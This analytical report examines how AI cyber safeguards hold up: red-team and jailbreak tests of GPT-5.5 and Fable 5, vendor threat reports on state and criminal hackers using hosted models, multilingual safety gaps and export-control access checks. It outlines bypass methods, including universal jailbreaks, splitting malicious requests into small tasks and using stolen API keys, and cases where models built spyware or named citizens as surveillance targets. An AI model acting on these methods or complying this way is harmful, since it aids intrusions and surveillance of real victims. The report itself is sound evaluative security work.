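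Both companies also point to vetted access. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack, and Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told AsiaOne that developers should control who gets which abilities rather than simply remove the safeguards. But defenders need to be vetted before an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its defensive tier within two days, which is slow for a company with an intruder in its network. Defenders in countries that OpenAI's programme doesn't serve can't join it at all, though they can download GLM-5.2.

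## How well refusals and classifiers hold under expert testing

Blocks that frustrate defenders are easier to justify if they stop attackers. Developers and outside specialists test this by attacking a model's safeguards before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany their new models. In these tests, the safeguards stopped almost every casual attempt, but some experts with a few hours or days got much further.

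### Fixed sets of requests

The simplest test puts a prepared set of requests to a model and counts the mistakes. OpenAI reports how GPT-5.5's compliance with its cyber policy compares with that of two older models:

| Model | Cases from real traffic | Artificial cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 97.5% |

On the cases from real traffic, GPT-5.5's error rate was 7.2%, double GPT-5.4's 3.6%. The cases were deliberately hard, so the model should make far fewer errors in everyday use. Some of the test errors may also have been needless refusals.

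Anthropic ran Fable 5 through ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Like the similar result for Fable 5.1, this result covers only people who ask openly. The average of 27 turns suggests that a classifier may need to see a fair amount of an attack before recognising it. Anthropic doesn't report how far the model had got by then.

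An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Fable 5 harmful single requests, both plainly and with 30 jailbreaks that were already public. Fable 5 complied with none of them. But AISI, testing the same launch version of the safeguards, found a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours. A developer can train its classifiers on public jailbreaks, but AISI's testers were free to invent new ones. Resisting public jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

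### Six hours against GPT-5.5

AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, and in long sessions where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI doesn't say how many queries there were. An attacker who gets forbidden content from the model still has to use it against a real target to break in.

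OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether they worked because the version it received had a configuration fault. Experts beat one version of GPT-5.5's safeguards in less than a working day, and the public doesn't know how long the final version would have lasted.

OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but not how hard it would be to find another. The same limit applies to the 99% figure for the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order.

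### Eight attempts on Fable 5

Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-teamers. The model's system card describes eight relevant tests. Several of them used Claude Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to harmful single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
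| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
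| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |

AISI got the furthest against Fable 5 itself. After early success with single questions, it extended its technique to long tasks in which the model uses tools on its own. The jailbreak sometimes let the model carry out several malicious steps, but AISI couldn't reliably get it to complete an attack, and was still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale. Whether Anthropic is right that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition of "universal", because AISI's technique worked on more than one kind of harmful question but not reliably on the long tasks that make up a real intrusion.

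AISI explicitly warns against using the effort its testing took to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models. Testers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, while Fable 5's resisted in part for more than two days. But AISI had a short window to test Fable 5 and spent some of it adapting its methods to a new kind of long task.

Anthropic's automated attacker allows a fairer comparison because it tried the same tasks on several models. The attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained without refusals, could see when the safeguards blocked it and go back to try again. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. These results are good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than its predecessors', at least against an automated attacker of that ability.

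However, an attacker whom Fable 5 blocks usually falls back to Opus 4.8, on which the automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks. Fable 5's stronger safeguards therefore make little difference for work that Opus 4.8 can do. They matter for attacks that only Fable 5 can carry out, but these tasks weren't designed to measure such attacks.

The public bounty drew the most attempts. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, received about 100,000, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. That is an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so most of them can't have involved much thought. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks that defenders also perform. Anthropic discloses that participants had no direct programming access, which kept them from automating attacks on a large scale, and that they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal with a paid developer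 account would have programming access.

Trajectory Labs' result looks more worrying to me than its place in the card suggests, given which model was used in place of Fable 5.

 

Its testers used Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. In Anthropic's own Firefox test, with safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, while Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, did so in 88.4%. If the same jailbreak worked on Fable 5, attackers would have a model far better at writing exploits. Trajectory Labs had developed the jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version, which suggests that frequent updates slow attackers down.

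### Fable 5.1 and the problem of counting

In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 resisted its automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the test since June, removing two tasks, adding seven and using a newer model to check for false successes. It reran the older models on the new version, so the September scores are comparable with each other but not with the 5% from June.

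Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted repair work and the other ten consisted of requests its policy also allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps.

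Anthropic therefore counts no exploit that Fable 5.1 completed alone. That is a reasonable way to judge the model's safeguards, but an attacker only cares whether the exploit works. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help, which would make the four cases harmless. It describes no test of this, though an obvious one would be to run the weaker model alone on the same four tasks.

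Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained on various red-teaming strategies, to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information for two of the dual-use ones.

Gray Swan also gave Fable 5.1 a set of 24 code files, each with a known flaw. The model identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, but produced no working exploits. Anthropic doesn't count this as a failure, because its policy now permits such work. Amazon's researchers reported similar results in June. A policy change can therefore reclassify a jailbreak as an ordinary answer, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

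Outsiders and developers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A shared severity scale could help settle such arguments, but Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak no points for discoverability if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1, but a technique that AISI found and kept secret would start with a zero on one of the scale's four measures, even though another skilled team could still find it.

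### What the scores leave out

For the Fable 5 tests, Anthropic chose tasks that models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. This was sensible, because a failure is then probably due to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. But as a result, most of the tests don't show whether a jailbreak would unlock the model's most dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting a difficult, unknown flaw.

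The testing periods were also short. 10a Labs spent 20 hours on ransomware, which is half a working week for one person, while a government hacking group could assign a team for months. A failed attempt of that length gives a rough minimum for the effort required. A successful one is more informative because it proves that the safeguards can be broken and puts an upper limit on the effort that team needed.

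Developers also keep changing the safeguards. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's test, and Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in July, so neither set of results applies exactly to what customers went on to use. The changes may have strengthened the safeguards, but a developer trying to reduce false positives may also weaken them by accident.

Developers also decide what to publish. They do include unflattering results, and both AISI findings are public because OpenAI and Anthropic put them in their system cards. But the robustness chapter of the Fable 5.1 card contains no result from AISI, and readers can't tell from it whether the institute succeeded in its unfinished attack on Fable 5, gave up or moved on to something else.

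None of the tests described here covers Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, and earlier scores don't carry over to them. AISI's Zero Energy test of Astra ran without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is again the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. A jailbreak that completely defeated Fable's cyber safeguards would therefore give any customer the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

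### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker who keeps trying may still get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. Assuming for illustration that attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance for a safeguard that blocks 99.9%.

| Attempts | At least one success, 99% blocked | At least one success, 99.9% blocked |
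|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that flags a request once will probably flag it again. In the extreme case, one technique in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average block rate is still 99%, but someone who picks one technique at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success.

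The average attempt in a contest is a poor guide to what a determined expert will achieve, because attackers learn from each failure and one good technique can unlock many requests at once. In the public bounty, two attempts in about 100,000 succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 0.2% chance of success, but AISI got its first results against Fable 5 within hours.

Account suspension limits how often an attacker can try and how much he can learn. If the developer in the example closed each account after five attempts, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of success per account and would need 14 accounts for an even chance. Suspensions barely slow him down if new accounts are easy to get, but they may well make him give up if each one requires a new identity document and payment card.

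The published tests mostly leave out account suspension. Anthropic's automated attacker could make hundreds of calls and rewind after each block, and Anthropic doesn't describe any point at which the attacker would lose its account. In this respect, the tests are harder on the safeguards than real use is. But suspension is often the only penalty for users abroad, so it would be useful to know how many blocked attempts developers tolerate in practice before suspending an account.

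### Users who write in other languages

OpenAI and Anthropic don't state which languages their cyber testers used, so their results may not hold for someone who writes in Hausa or Korean. Anthropic does test its models' general behaviour in seven languages, among them Korean, Hindi and Arabic but not Hausa, with requests that fall under 16 of its policies. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests. Adding the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app raised this to 99.53%.

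These figures are averages over all seven languages, so the score for one language could be much lower. If the languages had equal weight and six scored 97%, a score of 81% in the seventh would still give an average of about 94.67%. The figures also combine cyber requests with requests about very different subjects, such as drugs and violence.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) study languages that safety researchers often neglect. They built a test in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, with about 2,000 requests per language. For each language, they used an AI model to write scenarios set in a country where people speak it, each with two safe and two unsafe requests. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and reviewed the translations.

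The team then asked various models to sort the requests into safe and unsafe. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms and reaches 100% only if there are no mistakes. Nearly half of the guardrail models, which are classifiers built for this purpose, scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, since the requests were split roughly evenly between safe and unsafe. General-purpose models did better than the guardrail models. The models that were best at recognising unsafe requests often had the largest gaps between English and the African languages.

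Models often failed to help with unsafe requests in these languages because their answers were too poor to be useful, not because they refused. That gives some protection, but it will disappear as the models become more fluent unless their refusals also improve. Further training on the researchers' data substantially improved safety, so developers can probably narrow the gap if they collect such data.

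AfriGuard doesn't test cyber safeguards, which could hold up better. Program code looks much the same whatever language the user writes in, so a monitor that checks the model's answer may recognise an exploit even if it handles the question poorly. Confirming this would require giving a fully protected model the same cyber tasks in several languages. A weakness in one language would also affect more than the countries where people speak it, because users anywhere can write in that language.

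### Users in other countries

None of these tests compares results by user location. Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of their classifiers suggest that location would make little difference to the classifiers' results, because they examine the conversation and the model's response. The same request in English should get the same result from Lagos as from Los Angeles.

Any difference between countries is more likely to appear after a request is blocked. To measure it, testers would need to hold accounts in several countries and record how many blocked requests each developer allows before suspending an account, how soon it does so, and how much it costs to open another one.

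## What attackers abroad have done with hosted models

Threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best public evidence of what happens when people abroad use hosted models to try to rob or spy on organisations. These reports describe real attackers the companies have caught, unlike red-team tests, in which the testers hand over their findings at the end.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, records that the operators got past Claude's safeguards and used its coding agent against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent worked on every stage, from reconnaissance to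 stealing data.

Anthropic called this a fundamental shift. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it contains the most detailed public account of misuse that hosted models failed to block.

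### Russian spies and Ukrainian drones

One of the groups, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies. Anthropic thinks the group works for the Russian state, and says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

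Many of the attacks succeeded. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

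The group used AI at every stage. Claude helped to draw up target lists, build the tools, run commands inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose the targets and adjusted the automated workflows when needed. When a security product began to detect the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time by learning to detect new malware, but Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond.

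Anthropic says that in all its hacking cases it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. For GTG-20006, it doesn't say when the operation began, how many accounts the group used or how it noticed them. Microsoft published an analysis of one of the group's methods in July 2026, so outsiders had seen at least part of the campaign by then. Anthropic doesn't say whether it acted before or after Microsoft published.

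### Three weeks on a stolen key

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of operators that it suspects are affiliates. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a ransom. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

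During these break-ins the operators also stole API keys for their victims' AI accounts. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued to attack a non-profit they had already broken into. Anthropic says all the stolen keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. It banned the accounts it could link to the affiliates, added detection measures, and contacted authorities and victims.

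Requests made with a stolen key normally face the same model refusals and classifiers as the customer's own, so for three weeks the screening let through enough help for at least one successful intrusion. The thief gains the identity of a real business, can hide among its ordinary traffic, and leaves it with the bill. Checking identities at sign-up would not have prevented this, because the customer was genuine. Suspending the account is also awkward, because it cuts off the victim.

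Anthropic doesn't say how the three weeks ended. Its monitoring may have caught the thief, or the customer may have noticed the extra usage and cancelled the key. That is probably the most important missing fact in the case for judging the safeguards.

### Students, an activist and a hunt for an unreleased model

The report describes several other groups that used Claude for hacking or to build hacking tools:

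| Actor | What the actor achieved | Time span Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state spies | Email from at least eight organisations, drone technology | None |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Over a terabyte from one company, data from about 200 customers of another | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies | Student and citizen records, unknown flaws in a security product | None |
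| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | Access inside at least 14 of 42 targets | A month on stolen keys |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist | AI keys from one vendor, then attacks on about 30 AI companies | About four days for the 30 attacks |
| GTG-30006, an Iranian malware developer | Spyware and tools for stealing email, but no live attacks through Claude | None |

The Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They set Claude to look for software flaws around the clock. It helped them find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which they confirmed in their own lab. In one month, it also helped them find more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment. Anthropic most wanted to keep Fable 5 from finding difficult, unknown flaws for the public, but these operators were already finding some with Claude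 models that had lighter safeguards.

They were foreign users to Anthropic, but may have been within reach of some police force. They used automated workflows against targets outside China and concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside the country.

The activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. One stolen dataset contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a search service on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Anthropic believes one person built all of it.

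The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach, through companies that work with AI developers, a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. This is the clearest case in the report of a restriction that held against a determined attacker. It worked by limiting access to the model, so it did not depend on a classifier recognising a harmful request.

Anthropic places none of these hackers in the United States, although for some it gives only the language they spoke. It reports no arrests in the hacking cases.

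The attacks were mostly familiar, relying on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the change as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. Anthropic reports breaches completed in two to three hours and single operators handling dozens of victims at once. It estimates uplift by comparing an attacker who has AI with one who doesn't. It doesn't apply the stricter test of measuring what Claude added beyond the other models and tools these people could have used.

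### What Claude refused and what it missed

Anthropic mentions no refusals in its accounts of the five larger hacking operations. The only count of refusals is from the case of the Iranian malware developer, who used free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. The safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions, and Claude helped build spyware that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

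Other cases in the report follow the same pattern. Two Iranian surveillance units got refusals when they openly asked for profiles of people or propaganda, but many of their requests for surveillance software went through. Claude refused to write a report on potential troublemakers for a user linked to Chinese security services. When asked again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a linked case it complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" here, and says it is using the findings to train its models and build new safeguards.

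Karne found the same weakness with indirect requests in tests. Surveillance software is especially easy to ask for indirectly because a request for one piece of it can look like any other programming job.

A refusal can reduce harm even if the operation continues. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist continued the campaign with a story attributed to anonymous sources instead, which left those people a little safer.

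A refusal alone did not end any of the hacking operations Anthropic describes. This is weaker evidence against the safeguards than it seems, because someone who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate or write about. The safeguards may have turned away thousands of such people without any of them appearing in a report.

### How long detection took

Anthropic rarely says how soon it noticed an attacker. For hacking, the closest it comes is reporting how long attackers used stolen keys, which was three weeks for one key and a month for the several keys the activist used. Anthropic may have known about the attackers for part of that time.

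Even so, the attacks were much faster. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Monitoring that catches an attacker after three weeks can't prevent the early attacks, but the 30 days of data Anthropic now keeps would let investigators reconstruct them and warn the victims.

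If safeguards only have to make misuse expensive and detect it quickly, they failed on both counts in the stolen-key cases. The attackers used other people's accounts for weeks, at the owners' expense. There isn't enough public information to judge how quickly GTG-20006 and the Changsha group were detected.

Some investigations also began with a tip from outside. A group that tracks Russian mercenaries alerted Anthropic to the propagandist in the Central African Republic, and information from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political accounts in Kenya. Neither case involved hacking, but both suggest that sharing information between companies and researchers helps developers find people their own monitoring missed.

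### The reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published much less about hacking in the past year. Its newest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence. The useful hacking cases date from October 2025, long before OpenAI sold any model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

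OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that tried to develop malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups, partly because the operators posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, when OpenAI's safeguards blocked their direct requests, the operators asked for step-by-step coding help instead. OpenAI then banned the accounts.

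The effect of that refusal depends on the user's skill. A user who gets help only with parts of a program has to know which parts are needed and how to fit them together. Experienced criminals can usually do this, but a beginner might not be able to.

iTnews reports in *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* that state-backed hackers from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea all misused Google's Gemini models in 2025, despite the company's efforts to prevent it. Some of them lied about who they were. In November 2025, Google wrote that groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of their operations.

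Google's tone has changed since. In February 2026, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, Google was writing of "industrial-scale" use. In September, it warned that AI was giving attackers with modest resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The November edition of the tracker describes attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous teams of AI agents, and Anthropic describes a similar shift.

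Google's threat reports draw on what it sees in Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, a company it owns that investigates break-ins for the victims. This makes Google a more useful source, because an investigator inside a victim's network can find traces of an AI-assisted attack that no developer's monitor flagged. But the reports also cover other companies' AI tools, so the trend they describe is weak evidence of how well Gemini's safeguards work.

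Ranking the three companies by these reports would be a mistake. Anthropic would look worst because it has published the most failures, and in the most detail, but it may just disclose more of its failures than the others do.

### No hacking found on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says that all the hacking cases in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse of either model in the report was a case of illicit distillation. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which it says greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

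That could well be right. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker got much further with Opus 4.8 than with Fable 5. Real attackers who tried both would soon have learned which was easier. But the report can't rule out at least three other explanations.

One reason is that Fable was available for just under a quarter of the nine months that the report covers. It was on sale for about three days in June and then from July 1, or roughly 65 days in total. Mythos went only to selected partners. As a rough illustration, suppose there were eight unrelated hacking cases spread evenly over the nine months, and half of the attackers would have chosen Fable whenever it was on sale. Each case would then have about a 12% chance of involving Fable, and there would be about a 36% chance that none of the eight did, even if Fable's safeguards had no effect. Some attackers who began in July or August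 may also still have been under investigation in September.

Attackers also may not have needed a better model. Using stolen passwords and breaking into unpatched equipment don't require Fable's skills, and the cheaper models were evidently good enough to steal from an airline or a drone maker. But this may not explain everything, because the extortionist tried very hard to reach an unreleased Claude model.

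If an attacker started on Fable, was blocked, and then got useful help from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic could record the case as Opus misuse. The victim might be no better off even though Fable's safeguards had worked as designed.

Anthropic may also have missed some bypasses, because the more completely someone defeated Fable's classifiers, the less likely Anthropic would be to find out from its own monitoring.

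The absence of known cases is weak evidence that the safeguards on Fable held, and the test results are better evidence. The statement also doesn't cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which came out after the period it describes.

### What threat reports leave out

These reports are good evidence that safeguards failed in particular cases, but much weaker evidence of how often safeguards succeed, because nobody publishes the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported by the company since February 2024. That is about two a month, including scams and propaganda as well as hacking. This figure is consistent with OpenAI catching nearly every network or only one in a hundred.

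An increase in cases is just as hard to interpret, because there may be more attackers or the company may have hired more investigators. Anthropic adds that its cases do not represent typical misuse, since it chose the most notable and novel ones.

The attackers who get caught are probably the careless ones. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his server's address and left passwords unsecured. Iranian officials carefully hid their location but then told Claude which institutions they worked for. A disciplined intelligence service that keeps its purpose out of the conversation would be harder to detect, and governments worry most about this kind of foreign user.

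Attribution to a country or a group is often uncertain too. Anthropic calls the people behind the 2025 campaign Chinese state-sponsored, while MITRE ATT&CK lists only a "likely China nexus". OpenAI had fairly solid evidence in one case, because somebody had reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that also sent phishing messages. In another, it relied on similarities between some Korean-language accounts and a security company's report about attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. Language is weak evidence of location, and measuring how well safeguards work against users abroad requires knowing which users were abroad.

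A developer also can't see the parts of an attack that happen outside its platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in their work, so each company may see only a fragment. The evidence for some of the damage in Anthropic's report is the criminals' own claims. The operators who said they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, for example, had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

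The companies also have incentives that could skew their reports either way. A frightening report makes a model look capable, and a long list of bans makes its developer look vigilant. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which summarises the company's November findings, also promotes a Google security product. But a company that sells to the public has good reason not to disclose its worst failures. Anthropic's admissions about the stolen keys and the uneven refusals count in its favour because it could easily have left them out.

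Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims. The company publishes technical traces of several operations, such as internet addresses, which other security teams can use to look for the same attackers, and Microsoft's July analysis supports part of its description of GTG-20006. But only Anthropic can see what Claude was asked and how it answered. Its claims would be much easier to judge if it published how many accounts it suspends for hacking with each model, and how long each account had been active before Anthropic noticed.

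## Whether access can be restricted by location or nationality

Developers can block people who don't try to hide their location, but organised groups have repeatedly got past location checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Iran, but according to its September report, a group probably working from Changsha used the model to find software flaws, and Iranian surveillance units used it to write software. Citizenship is even harder to check, because most of what a developer knows about its customers is unrelated to their citizenship.

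### Rules on countries, owners and citizens

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers may use the company's programming interface. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on it. OpenAI may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses the service from an unlisted country or offers it to people there. The list includes Afghanistan and Yemen, so a country's presence on it does not mean that American police could get someone arrested there.

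Anthropic similarly limits its consumer app to people "physically located" in a supported region, according to its support pages. The rule therefore allows a Chinese citizen living in Paris to use Claude but excludes an American on a business trip to Shanghai.

Since September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* has also barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic shared Representative Moolenaar's worry about what Chinese law could force such companies to do. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the ban also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and an Anthropic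 executive accepted that the company would lose some business to competitors.

US export law adds a test based on citizenship and residence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export regulations. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, BIS's *Part 734* treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a *deemed export*. For example, when a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in Texas, her employer has exported it to Brazil. The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same code to Brazil, and BIS guidance exempts anyone with permanent residence in the United States.

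The deemed export rule mostly comes up when a company shares technology with its own staff, whose passports and visas it can check first. The rule doesn't fit customers of a hosted model well. A deemed export requires someone to reveal technology or source code, and the definition excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't easily read. Someone who asks Claude a question sees the answer but not the code or weights behind it, which is closer to running a program than to reading one. Some answers might themselves contain controlled technology. The June order avoided this difficulty by controlling access itself.

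### What each check shows

Developers have several ways of checking who a customer is, and each one gives them a different piece of information:

| Check | What the developer learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to come from | Where the user is, if the traffic passes through another country |
| Phone number | Which country the number belongs to | Who is using the phone |
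| Payment card | The card's country and billing address | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Identity document | A name, a face and the government that issued the document | Often citizenship, and who uses the account afterwards |
| Company records | Where a company is registered and who its declared owners are | Hidden owners, and the citizenship of its staff |

A Frenchwoman working in Boston on a temporary visa could have an American internet connection, phone, bank card, driving licence and employer. She would pass every check in the table, even though the June order barred her. An American who has lived in Lyon for twenty years would look French on all of these checks unless he showed his passport.

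Identity documents come closest to establishing citizenship, but Anthropic accepts driving licences, which many governments issue to foreign residents. Even a passport isn't enough to apply the export rules. An Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States would show an Indian passport, but the rules don't treat him as a foreign person. A passport also doesn't show whether its holder has since become a citizen of another country.

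Network addresses are least reliable for locating the people governments worry about most. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes that most China-linked attackers use covert networks to disguise where their traffic comes from, according to Lawfare. An attacker who already does this to break into companies can hide their location from a model's developer with little extra effort.

A developer learns more by combining these signals than from any one of them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* recommends comparing account, payment and network data to find activity spread over many accounts. This comparison can show that a hundred supposedly separate customers are one organisation, but it doesn't show anyone's citizenship.

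### Why the June order affected everyone

When the June order arrived, Anthropic could have blocked foreign network addresses within hours, which would have cut off most users abroad. But it would still have been serving foreign nationals in America, whom none of these checks could have identified. Because criminal penalties were possible, the only safe way to comply was to switch the models off for all customers.

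Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that people also reach a model through internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. When a bank's software sends Claude a request, Anthropic can tell it came from the bank's account, but not which employee prompted it. The bank would have to check the nationality of everyone who uses that software, including contractors and foreign affiliates. Some employees may not know a tool they use relies on Claude.

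The government could have asked for less, as it does for certain encryption software sent over the internet. Under the export regulations, the sender of that software must check that the receiving address doesn't belong to a foreign government, and the recipient must acknowledge the export rules and declare that the software isn't for government use. A similar rule could have let Anthropic keep serving anyone with an American address who declared that they were not a foreign person. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence services, which could easily make a false declaration.

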